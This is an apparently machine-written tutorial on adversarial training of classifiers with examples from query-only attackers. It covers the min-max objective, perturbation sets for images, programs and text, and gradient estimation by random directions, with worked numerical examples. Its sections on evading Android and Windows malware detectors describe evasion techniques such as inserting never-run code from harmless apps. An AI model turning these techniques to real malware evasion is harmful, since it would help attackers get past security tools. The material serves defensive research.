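# Adversarial training with examples from a query-only attacker

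## The training objective and the attacker who sees only outputs

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's weights, which training adjusts step by step to lower a loss, a number that grows as the correct class's score falls behind the others. An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong while its true label stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists spam filters in 2004 among the early targets. In 2013 two research groups independently found that following gradients produces such inputs for neural networks.

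Adversarial training defends a classifier against adversarial examples by generating them during training and teaching the classifier their correct labels. Most trainers generate them from the classifier's gradients. The alternative is to submit altered inputs to the classifier, observe its outputs, and keep the alterations that worsen its predictions most.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when each number in the input changes slightly. In a neural network, one backward pass through the layers computes all these rates. A query-only, or black-box, attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attack is score-based if the outputs include class scores, and label-only if they contain only the predicted class. NIST calls this second kind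 "decision-based". NIST also has a gray-box category for attackers in between, such as someone who knows the architecture but not the weights.

Real services often return more than a bare label but less than the full set of scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, defined three restricted attackers: one with a cap on queries, one who sees only part of the output, and one who sees only labels. They also made Google's commercial image-recognition service return an answer they had chosen. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers by similar criteria. They built the best attack to date for services that return only the top few scores, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker who sees the top scores can always ignore them and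 use the label alone, so the result reflects how little work the top-scores setting had received.

Suya and colleagues also separate attackers who can query the target before committing to an input from those who cannot. A malware author, for example, may never be able to run the victim's scanner. An attacker without query access has to rely on a transfer attack. They build or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and send the result to the real target, hoping it also works there. Hybrid attacks combine a substitute model with queries to the target.

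Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that attacks that see only a model's output labels can match white-box attacks, given enough queries. The number of queries matters a great deal in training, because the attack has to run repeatedly over the whole dataset.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed one thing: before the model receives an input, an adversary may alter it. The objective becomes

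min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss. The alteration δ is added to the input, and the perturbation set S contains every alteration the attacker may make. For images, S commonly lets each pixel value change by at most some ε, which limits the maximum norm of δ. E is the average over the data, taken in practice over a finite training set.

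The formula contains two nested problems. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by searching S for the alteration with the highest loss at the current weights. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by changing the weights to reduce the loss on those alterations, which are held fixed. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two, running the attack on each input in a small batch and then updating the weights once. On the next batch, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

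Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939. In 2015, two groups applied a version to neural networks, using single-step attacks. The 2017 paper added evidence that the inner problem is manageable. A neural network's loss, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, so a search might get stuck on a low one. The team tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to S after each. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. A higher, isolated peak could still exist, but the experiment suggests that gradient steps would rarely find it.

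The training objective does not depend on what the attacker knows, so the maximum loss over S is the same for a white-box attacker and for one who sees only labels. Weights that keep this maximum small protect against both. Access affects only how close a given search comes to the maximum and how much work it takes.

The attacker's level of access also doesn't determine the trainer's. Usually one organisation runs both the attack and the training on the same machine. The attack routine queries the model and receives only its outputs. The training routine, which has full access to the model, then takes the altered input, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates them as usual. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who study label-only attacks, describe the outer loop as standard minimisation by stochastic gradient descent. So "black-box" adversarial training normally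 means that the examples came from queries, and seldom that the trainer lacked gradients.

### A classifier with two features

The whole cycle can be worked by hand in a small example. Let the weights be w = (2, −1) and the input x = (0.4, 0.3), with true label +1. The classifier outputs +1 when the score w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. Here the score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the classifier is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), is 0.474. The attacker may move each feature by up to 0.2, so the perturbation set is a square around x.

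Suppose the attacker sees scores but not weights. Three queries are enough to estimate the gradient by finite differences:

- At (0.4, 0.3) the loss is 0.4741.
- With the first feature raised by 0.01, the score is 0.52 and the loss falls to 0.4666, a rate of about −0.750.
- With the second feature raised by 0.01 instead, the score is 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.4779, a rate of about +0.379.

The true rates are −0.755 and +0.378. The attacker needs only their signs, which show that lowering the first feature and raising the second increases the loss. Moving each by the full 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.5), and a fourth query returns a score of −0.1. The classifier outputs −1 there, and the loss has risen to 0.744. Because the model is linear, the lowest score any attacker can reach in the square is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.1, so no other point in the square has a higher loss.

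A label-only attacker learns nothing from the same small nudges, since all three queries return +1. Trying all four corners of the square would work, because one of them gives −1, but with d features there are 2^d corners to try. Finite differences need only d + 1 queries per gradient estimate, but this is still a lot for images. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so each estimate takes 3,073 queries and a seven-step attack takes 21,511. Most work on query-only search algorithms tries to reduce this number.

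The trainer, who has full access to the weights, then trains on the altered input (0.2, 0.5) with label +1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −0.525 × (0.2, 0.5), and one step of size 1 against it moves the weights to about (2.105, −0.738). The lowest score in the square is now about 0.05, so no allowed alteration of this input causes an error any more. The trainer could have read the signs of the gradient with respect to the input directly from the weights, without the attacker's queries, and for a model this simple there would be no reason to do anything else.

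### The weight gradient at the worst input

The update used the gradient at one particular altered input, although the worst alteration may change as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows that the outer gradient needs no extra term for this change. In the version that Mądry and colleagues state, the perturbation set must be compact and the loss must have a gradient in the weights that varies continuously. If there is then a single worst alteration δ*, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. Informally, this is because the worst-case loss and the loss at δ* agree to first order near the current weights.

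The two-feature model's worst-case loss has an explicit formula, the logistic loss of w·x − 0.2(|w₁| + |w₂|), so the trainer's gradient can be checked. Differentiating this formula gives −0.525 × (0.4 − 0.2, 0.3 + 0.2), which matches the gradient the trainer used.

Under the theorem, an alteration found through queries serves the outer update exactly as well as one found through gradients, provided it is the maximiser δ*. Real searches rarely find the maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but reports that training still gives good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of alteration used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the outer update can be misleading if the inner solution is far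 from optimal, and notes that practitioners routinely stop the inner search early to save time.

Even when the search is perfect, several alterations may tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues argued that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a tie it can rise in both. Suppose two altered inputs have equal loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step along (−2, −1), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at rate 5 but raises the second at rate 1, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

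Ties between maximisers cause less trouble when the loss is convex in the weights, as in the two-feature model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the convex form of Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient. Subgradient methods converge if their step sizes shrink suitably, even though single steps may increase the loss. The losses of deep networks are not convex in the weights, and the nearly equal peaks that Mądry and colleagues observed suggest that near-ties are common in these networks.

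The remedy is to use several worst inputs at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises the argument that the best weight update depends on all the solutions of the inner problem. Latorre and colleagues approximate this update from a finite set of solutions. Their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, but they report that PGD training does better on networks with the common ReLU and batch-normalisation layers, and that current theory cannot explain why. With a query-only attacker, the remedy takes many more queries because each additional worst input needs its own search, and the practical results give little reason to use it.

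### What a weak search leaves behind

Any alteration a search returns belongs to S, so its loss is at most the maximum over S. The loss measured during adversarial training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing this bound guarantees nothing about the worst-case loss.

In the two-feature case, suppose the attacker's query budget runs out after the first feature. The best alteration available is then (0.2, 0.3), with a score of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644. The classifier still answers correctly, so the attacker reports failure, although (0.2, 0.5) would have worked. Label-only attacks typically fall short in a different way. According to Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, they commonly start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. In the ideal case, this ends at the smallest change that reaches the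 decision boundary. In this example, that change is one sixth in each feature, to about (0.233, 0.467), where the loss is 0.693 instead of the 0.744 at (0.2, 0.5).

One weight update of size 1 from each of these inputs, always starting from w = (2, −1), gives the following.

| Input used for the update | New weights | Score at the original input | Lowest score in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.4, 0.3) | (2.151, −0.887) | 0.594 | −0.013 |
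| First feature only, (0.2, 0.3) | (2.095, −0.857) | 0.581 | −0.010 |
| Nearest boundary point, (0.233, 0.467) | (2.117, −0.767) | 0.617 | 0.040 |
| Worst input, (0.2, 0.5) | (2.105, −0.738) | 0.621 | 0.052 |

The half-finished search helps barely more than no attack, even though the results look encouraging at the input it found, where the score rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and the loss falls. An attacker who kept testing only the first feature would never find the remaining error. The boundary point helps almost as much as the worst input, which is promising for label-only attacks, though only in a model this simple.

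The damage can be far larger with a neural network, because the weights adapt to the search. The outer minimisation can lower the measured loss by removing adversarial examples or by reshaping the model so that the search no longer finds them. Mądry and colleagues observed the second effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained two networks, one ten times wider than the other, on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. FGSM, the attack from the two-feature example, is exact for a linear model but only a rough approximation for a network.

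The two trained networks classified 90.9% and 95.1% of the test images correctly under FGSM. They scored lower on clean images, at 87.4% and 90.3%, which suggests that they had learned to recognise traces of the attack. Both scored 0.0% under seven steps of PGD with the same limit on the alteration. Networks trained on PGD examples scored 47.1% and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, but 43.7% and 45.8% under twenty, so the seven-step test had overstated their robustness by about four points.

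Using queries to make the examples does not in itself prevent this failure. A score-based attacker who estimates the gradient accurately and then takes one full step has reproduced FGSM with more computation. Query-made examples could help under gradient masking, where the model's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples, but only if the search explores more of the perturbation set than a single step does. NIST's general rule is that training against stronger attacks makes a model more resilient.

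### High loss and actual error

The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer, and so far we have used a higher loss as a proxy for that. An answer is either wrong or not, which leaves no gradient to follow, so attackers and trainers both use a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the trainer but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits how large the error can be, but raising it does not guarantee more error.

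Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One altered input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, a rival 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another altered input gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will pick the first input and miss the error.

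The problem arises only with three or more classes. With K classes, a cross-entropy above ln K means that the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class has a higher probability. A cross-entropy below ln 2 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct. Between ln 2 and ln K, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is correct. For ten classes, this interval runs from 0.69 to 2.30. For two classes it is empty, so the problem did not arise in the two-feature example, where the worst loss, 0.744, was above ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and the prediction was wrong.

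Robey and colleagues also work through an attack on a linear model with three classes, whose scores at the point (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), so the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest after a move straight up to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the model still picks the first class. A diagonal move of the same length, to about (0.57, −0.43), gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The model then picks the third class, although the cross-entropy is lower, about 0.92 against 0.97. The upward move reduces the first class's lead over both other classes, while the diagonal move lowers the first class's score less but raises the third class's score above it.

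Their solution gives the trainer and the attacker different objectives. The trainer keeps cross-entropy. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the alteration with the largest difference. If the largest possible difference is positive, the alteration causes an error; otherwise, the set contains no adversarial example. This equivalence holds only when the maximisation is exact, so the lower-bound problem remains for real searches. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora use a related approach for two-layer networks. They reflect the surrogate loss about the origin so that the attacker maximises a lower bound on the error, and they obtain a convergence guarantee for the inner search.

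On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues compared ten-step versions of ordinary PGD training and their own method, which avoids the mismatch, testing both with a stronger adaptive form of PGD. At the best checkpoint, their method classified 44.3% of attacked images correctly and PGD training 44.4%. At the end of training, theirs led by 44.1% to 42.6%, because PGD-trained models tend to lose robustness late in training. A trainer who keeps the best checkpoint therefore gains little from their method, and its separate search for every wrong class makes training considerably slower.

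A score-based attacker needs no extra information to change the objective. The difference between two classes' raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the attacker can compute the margin whenever a service returns all the probabilities. Searching for each rival class separately does take more queries, with nine searches per input when there are ten classes. Label-only attackers avoid the mismatch because they observe errors directly, but they have to find those errors without any slope to guide the search.

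## Setting the limits on what the attacker may change

The two-feature example took the perturbation set as given, a square reaching 0.2 in each direction. In practice the trainer has to choose this set, and should do so before any training. The attacks used in training and in testing both search it, so a trainer who adjusts it after seeing the results can make almost any classifier look robust. A workable procedure has five steps:

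1. Write down what the attacker can alter, such as every pixel of an uploaded photograph, or only code added to an existing app.
2. Write down what must stay the same for the true label to hold, and how to check it.
3. Turn both into a rule that a program can apply. For images this is usually a ball in some norm. For programs, text and records it is a list of permitted edits with a cap on their number.
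4. Choose the size limit and compare it with the distances between examples of different classes.
5. Decide separately how many queries the search may use.

### Norm balls and projection

A classifier takes an image as input in the form of a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The maximum-norm ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each number i. The Euclidean ball contains every x′ with √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε. The maximum norm limits the change to each number separately, while the Euclidean norm limits the combined change, so an attacker under the Euclidean limit can change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the rest.

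*Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 8/255 for the maximum norm and 128/255 for the Euclidean norm among its common training settings. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each brightness value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. This limit is a convention and varies with the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives typical values of 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10, and 0.005 for a subset of the larger photographs in ImageNet.

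Neither of the two usual balls, one limiting the change to each number to 8/255 and the other limiting the Euclidean distance to about 0.50, contains the other. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.0314 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. An attacker bound only by the Euclidean limit can change a single number by about 0.50, half its range and far more than 8/255.

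A search step can move the input outside the ball, and projection moves it back to the nearest point inside. For the maximum norm, the attacker clips each number in the input to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. For the Euclidean norm, if the change δ is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. In both cases, the attacker then clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.

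Suppose three numbers in an image are (0.50, 0.02, 0.97), the attacker proposes changing them by (0.05, −0.04, 0.01), and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. Maximum-norm projection reduces the change to (0.0314, −0.0314, 0.01). This would make the second number negative, so clipping sets it to 0, and the altered numbers are (0.531, 0, 0.98). The proposed change has Euclidean length 0.0648, so projecting it onto a Euclidean ball of the same radius multiplies it by 0.484, giving (0.024, −0.019, 0.005). Neither calculation involves the model, so a query-only attacker can project as often as needed without using any queries.

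The radius is an upper limit, and a good search also covers smaller changes. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained on single gradient steps of a fixed size, 8/255. Its accuracy under the same kind of attack stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had adapted to the size of the changes in its training examples and still made errors on images closer to the original.

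### How large the ball can be

Suppose two training inputs of opposite class are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). They are 0.3 apart in the maximum norm, because their first features differ by 0.3 and their second by only 0.1. The midpoint, (0.35, 0.45), is 0.15 from each. If ε exceeds 0.15, the balls of radius ε around the two inputs overlap in a region around the midpoint, and the objective requires the classifier to give every point there both labels. No classifier can do this, so the two inputs cannot both be robust, however good the search or the training. With ε this large, some of the allowed alterations violate the assumption that the true label stays the same.

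The smallest distance between examples of different classes therefore sets a ceiling on ε. Yang and colleagues measured this distance on four image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair with different labels is 0.212 apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap until ε passes 0.106, or about 27/255. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the distance is 0.094 and the ceiling is about 12/255, with three duplicate or very noisy images removed from the original 73,257. The usual values of ε are below the ceiling on all four datasets.

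Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, the input stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other. Measuring these distances requires every possible image of a class, including those in no dataset, so the proof shows that such a classifier exists but does not provide one.

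Passing this check is necessary but not enough, because the nearest training image of another class may be far away even though a smaller change, such as painting out one stroke of a digit, would alter what a person sees. Someone still has to look at a sample of images altered at the chosen ε.

### What a larger ε costs on unaltered inputs

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained otherwise identical networks at five values of ε and tested each with twenty-step PGD. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a wide 28-layer network classified correctly.

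| ε in training | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 94.7 | 78.7 | 14.1 |
| 2/255 | 93.2 | 81.9 | 28.3 |
| 4/255 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 39.8 |
| 8/255 | 86.4 | 78.1 | 45.1 |

If the limit is too tight, the classifier remains vulnerable to larger changes. Training at 2/255 gives only 28.3% accuracy under an attack at 8/255. But a looser limit than necessary reduces accuracy. If real attackers never go beyond 2/255, training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost seven points compared with training at 2/255, and also lowers accuracy under attack. The trade-off worsens as ε grows. Going from 1/255 to 2/255 loses about 1.5 points on unaltered images and gains 14 under the strongest attack, while going from 4/255 to 8/255 loses 4.5 and gains 5.3.

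The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.4% without adversarial training to 60.2% with training at 8/255. On MNIST, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports more than 99.4% for every model it compares, though MNIST is so easy that a small loss would hardly be visible. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports slightly lower test performance at 8/255 than at 4/255 on all its datasets. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), training at ε = 0.1 instead raised one network's average precision on unaltered recordings from 0.47 to 0.56.

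On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is well under the ceiling of 27/255, so overlapping balls cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute it to current training methods, which leave a wide gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. They narrowed this gap for some methods with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The tradeoff may shrink as methods improve, but a trainer choosing ε today still faces it.

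Hou and Liu tried to avoid choosing one ε by training a single network that takes ε as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.6% on unaltered images and 46.6% under attack at 8/255, both higher than for the network trained only at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the same design reached 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained only at that value. A defender also has to decide which ε to feed in, usually without knowing whether anyone has altered the image.

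### Permitted edits for programs, text and records

A norm ball makes sense for images because an attacker can alter each pixel independently and still have an image. Programs can't be altered as freely. Many Android malware detectors read a long list of zeros and ones showing which of thousands of features an app has, such as a permission or a call to a system function. Changing a 0 to a 1 requires adding real code, and changing a 1 to a 0 may break the malware. Researchers call the list of numbers the feature space and the actual programs the problem space. The trainer has to describe what the attacker can do in the problem space.

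*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for such attacks. The paper's own attack on Android malware detectors, which copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, illustrates all four.

- **Available transformations** are the edits the attacker can actually carry out. The Android attack only adds code and never removes any.
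- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does or means what it did before. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the condition is defined through a set of tests that both versions must pass. The Android attack places the added code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Early versions of the attack added suspiciously many permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore allowed each piece of code at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.
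- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the edits survive automatic cleaning before classification. A tool that deletes unreachable code would undo the attack, so the always-false conditions are written in a form that such tools find hard to resolve.

An edit to a program often changes features other than the intended one. To add one system call, the attacker must also supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, which can switch on other features. Usually no formula comparable to clipping can turn an arbitrary list of features into a working program, so the practical approach is to apply a permitted edit, recompute the features and query the classifier. This suits a query-only search, which needs no gradient through the step from program to features.

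*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes an attacker may make against a detector that reads reports of what a Windows program did while running. The reports have thirteen categories, including files, registry keys and commands. The attacker may add entries in every category and replace entries in every category except the system functions the program looks up, because replacing those could break the program. The attacker may never remove entries, because that would mean rewriting the program. If the attacker renames a file, the new name must appear everywhere the old one did. The cap of 1,000 or 2,000 edits is generous because the modified malware doesn't need to closely resemble the original.

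For text, the permitted changes are usually word substitutions. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, adopt four requirements from earlier work: the altered text should keep its meaning, remain grammatical, overlap with the original and arouse no suspicion. They compared DeepWordBug, which swaps characters (turning "poorly" into "pKorly"), with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, so most character swaps fail the preprocessing condition when the text is spell-checked first. Text that passes a spelling check may still lose its meaning. TextFooler changed "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which few people would write.

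The cap on replacements matters as much as the list of permitted synonyms. If a sentence has twenty words with ten permitted synonyms each, a cap of one replacement allows 201 versions, counting the original, and a trainer can try them all. Raising the cap to three increases the number of versions to 1,159,201.

For records such as network logs, the limits need to include rules that link the fields. In the traffic data that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. If a record shows 10 connections of 100 bytes each, an attacker who raises the total from 1,000 to 1,100 must also change one of the other two numbers. None of the examples they made with ordinary PGD satisfied the rules for this data. They also tested FENCE, an attack that changes one field and then recomputes the fields that depend on it, and all of its examples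 satisfied the rules.

### Why the trainer should not copy the attacker's query limit

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an input, while the query budget limits how many outputs the attacker may see when searching for a harmful change. Raising the query budget doesn't allow any new changes, but it improves the attacker's chance of finding the most harmful one allowed.

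Real attackers may have few queries, because services charge for them or block accounts that send too many. The training attack does not need the same limit, because a trainer querying their own model is limited only by computing power. A trainer who imitates a service's limit of 1,000 queries cannot finish even one finite-difference gradient estimate for a CIFAR-10 image, and will train on inputs well short of the worst case.

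A low query limit also protects less than it appears to, because attackers can train on other models first. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained an attack program on substitute Android malware detectors and then allowed it twenty label-only queries per app against the real targets. Where substitute and target shared a design and a feature space, it evaded detection for 96.6% of the malware, using 3.6 queries on average. When they hardened detectors, they removed the query limit and let the attack see confidence scores. They argue that defenders have complete access to their own models and should use the strongest realistic attacker. Limiting the attacker's access, they argue, would make a detector that is merely hard to search look robust.

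Computing power also limits the number of queries. Taking seven finite-difference steps for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require about 1.1 billion model evaluations per pass. A trainer may well have to stop earlier, but the stopping point should depend on what extra queries still find. The attacker's query limit should be applied in a separate test of how well the finished system resists attack in use.

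### When the set leaves out the real attack

A perturbation set can also be a reasonable size but contain the wrong changes. Suppose a malware detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is positive. A malicious app has a system call worth +2, which it needs, and a permission worth +1, so its score is 3. The attacker can add any five of ten harmless components worth −1 each, which brings the score down to −2.

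One trainer allows any single feature to change, as a small norm ball would. Removing the system call does the most damage, so the trainer adds the app without its call to the training data, labelled as malware. Suppose each update raises the weight of every feature present by 0.5. Only the permission's weight rises, and the real attack still succeeds with a score of −1.5. The training has made the detector better at catching the app without its system call, which is the one feature the attacker could never remove.

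Another trainer permits the right kind of edit but lists only five of the ten components. After an update on the app with all five added, the detector gives the same attack a score of 1.5 and catches it. An attacker who adds the other five still evades the detector with a score of −1, because the update did not change those components' weights. If the trainer had listed all ten, the next search would have found the other five, and one more update would have brought the score to 2.5 for any choice of five.

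In their antivirus study, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that training should cover all the edits an attacker can make, and only those. They warn that training on other changes may even reduce robustness to the edits an attacker can make.

McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete list of edits. Their edits were code fragments from harmless apps, with 3,143 fragments for the feature set in this test. Each fragment could add at most 3 permissions and 60 classes (units of program code), and the attack had at most 100 steps per app. They hardened seven detectors over repeated rounds against half of the fragments, then returned the withheld fragments to the attacker, 10% of the full list at a time.

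When the attacker could use only the fragments from training, the type of attack that had produced the training examples succeeded 8.7% of the time on average. With the full list, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The same attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened against the full list from the start, so the increase came from the edits missing in training, not from the size of the list. Against a second group of detectors, hardened with examples from a greedy attack, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The first group's advantage over the second therefore shrank from about 41 points on familiar edits to about 5 on the full list.

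These attackers could read the detectors' confidence scores without limit, so an ordinary malware author would probably do less well. Half the list is also a lot to leave out of training. But a low attack success rate with the edits used in training is weak evidence that the detector will resist edits the trainer left out, and attackers keep finding new ones. A trainer can estimate this risk before deployment by training a trial detector without some of the permitted edits and attacking it with those edits. The trainer can then use the complete list to train the final detector.

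## Finding adversarial examples from model outputs

Once the trainer has fixed the perturbation set, the attacker must find a harmful point in it using only queries. Gradient estimation and random search use class scores, while boundary search needs only labels. Genetic algorithms and learned policies suit text, programs and records, where the attacker picks from a list of edits. To make the methods comparable, suppose each gets 1,000 queries per input, which is a lot for a training loop.

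### Estimating the gradient with random directions

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, put the cost of finite differences with two queries per number at 536,406 queries per step for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. It is much cheaper to nudge all the numbers at once in a random direction and see whether the loss rises or falls. Ilyas and colleagues did this with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). One step goes as follows:

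1. Draw n random directions u₁, …, uₙ. Each is a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, where d is the number of numbers in the input.
2. For each direction, query the model at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small, and compute both losses from the returned scores.
3. Multiply each direction by its difference in loss and average the results: ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ
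4. Move the input and project it back onto the perturbation set: x ← Π(x + η·sign(ĝ)), where η is the step size and Π is the projection.

*Output Randomization* (2021) gives the same estimator and signed step. Ilyas and colleagues also add momentum, which mixes the estimates from earlier steps into the current one.

In the two-feature example, the true gradient of the loss was (−0.755, 0.378). Suppose the attacker draws the directions (1, 1) and (0.5, −1.5) and sets σ to 0.01. Along (1, 1), the two losses are 0.4703 and 0.4779, which gives a slope of −0.378. Along (0.5, −1.5), the slope is −0.944. The estimate is the average of −0.378 × (1, 1) and −0.944 × (0.5, −1.5), or about (−0.42, 0.52). It has the wrong proportions but the correct signs, so the signed step leads to the same corner of the square as before.

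Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) differs from NES mainly in its directions, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) groups the two as methods that estimate the full gradient from random samples.

### How accurate the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient g measures how good the estimate's direction is. It is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. For small steps, it is also the rise in loss from a step along ĝ as a fraction of the rise from an equally long step along g.

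When σ is small, the difference in loss along u is close to 2σ(g·u), so the estimate is (1/n) Σᵢ (g·uᵢ)uᵢ. The length of g does not affect the cosine, so we can set it to 1 and then need only two averages.

- **Overlap with the true gradient.** The average of ĝ·g is the average of (g·u)², which is 1.
- **Squared length of the estimate.** Expanding ‖ĝ‖² gives n² terms, each divided by n². In n of them a direction meets itself, and the term is (g·u)²‖u‖². This has the same average for every unit vector g, and its averages over d perpendicular choices of g add up to the average of ‖u‖⁴. For normal directions that average is d(d + 2), a standard result that Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, use in their own error bounds. Each of the n terms therefore averages d + 2. The other n(n − 1) terms pair independent directions and average 1. The total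 is [n(d + 2) + n(n − 1)]/n² = (n + d + 1)/n.

Dividing the overlap by the typical length gives a cosine of about √(n/(n + d + 1)). For SPSA, ‖u‖² is always d, and the same steps give √(n/(n + d − 1)), which is nearly the same for images.

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), the formula gives the cosines below. The last column shows how often a component's sign is right if all components of the true gradient are equally large.

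| Directions | Queries per step | Cosine | Signs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 55% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.79 | 90% |

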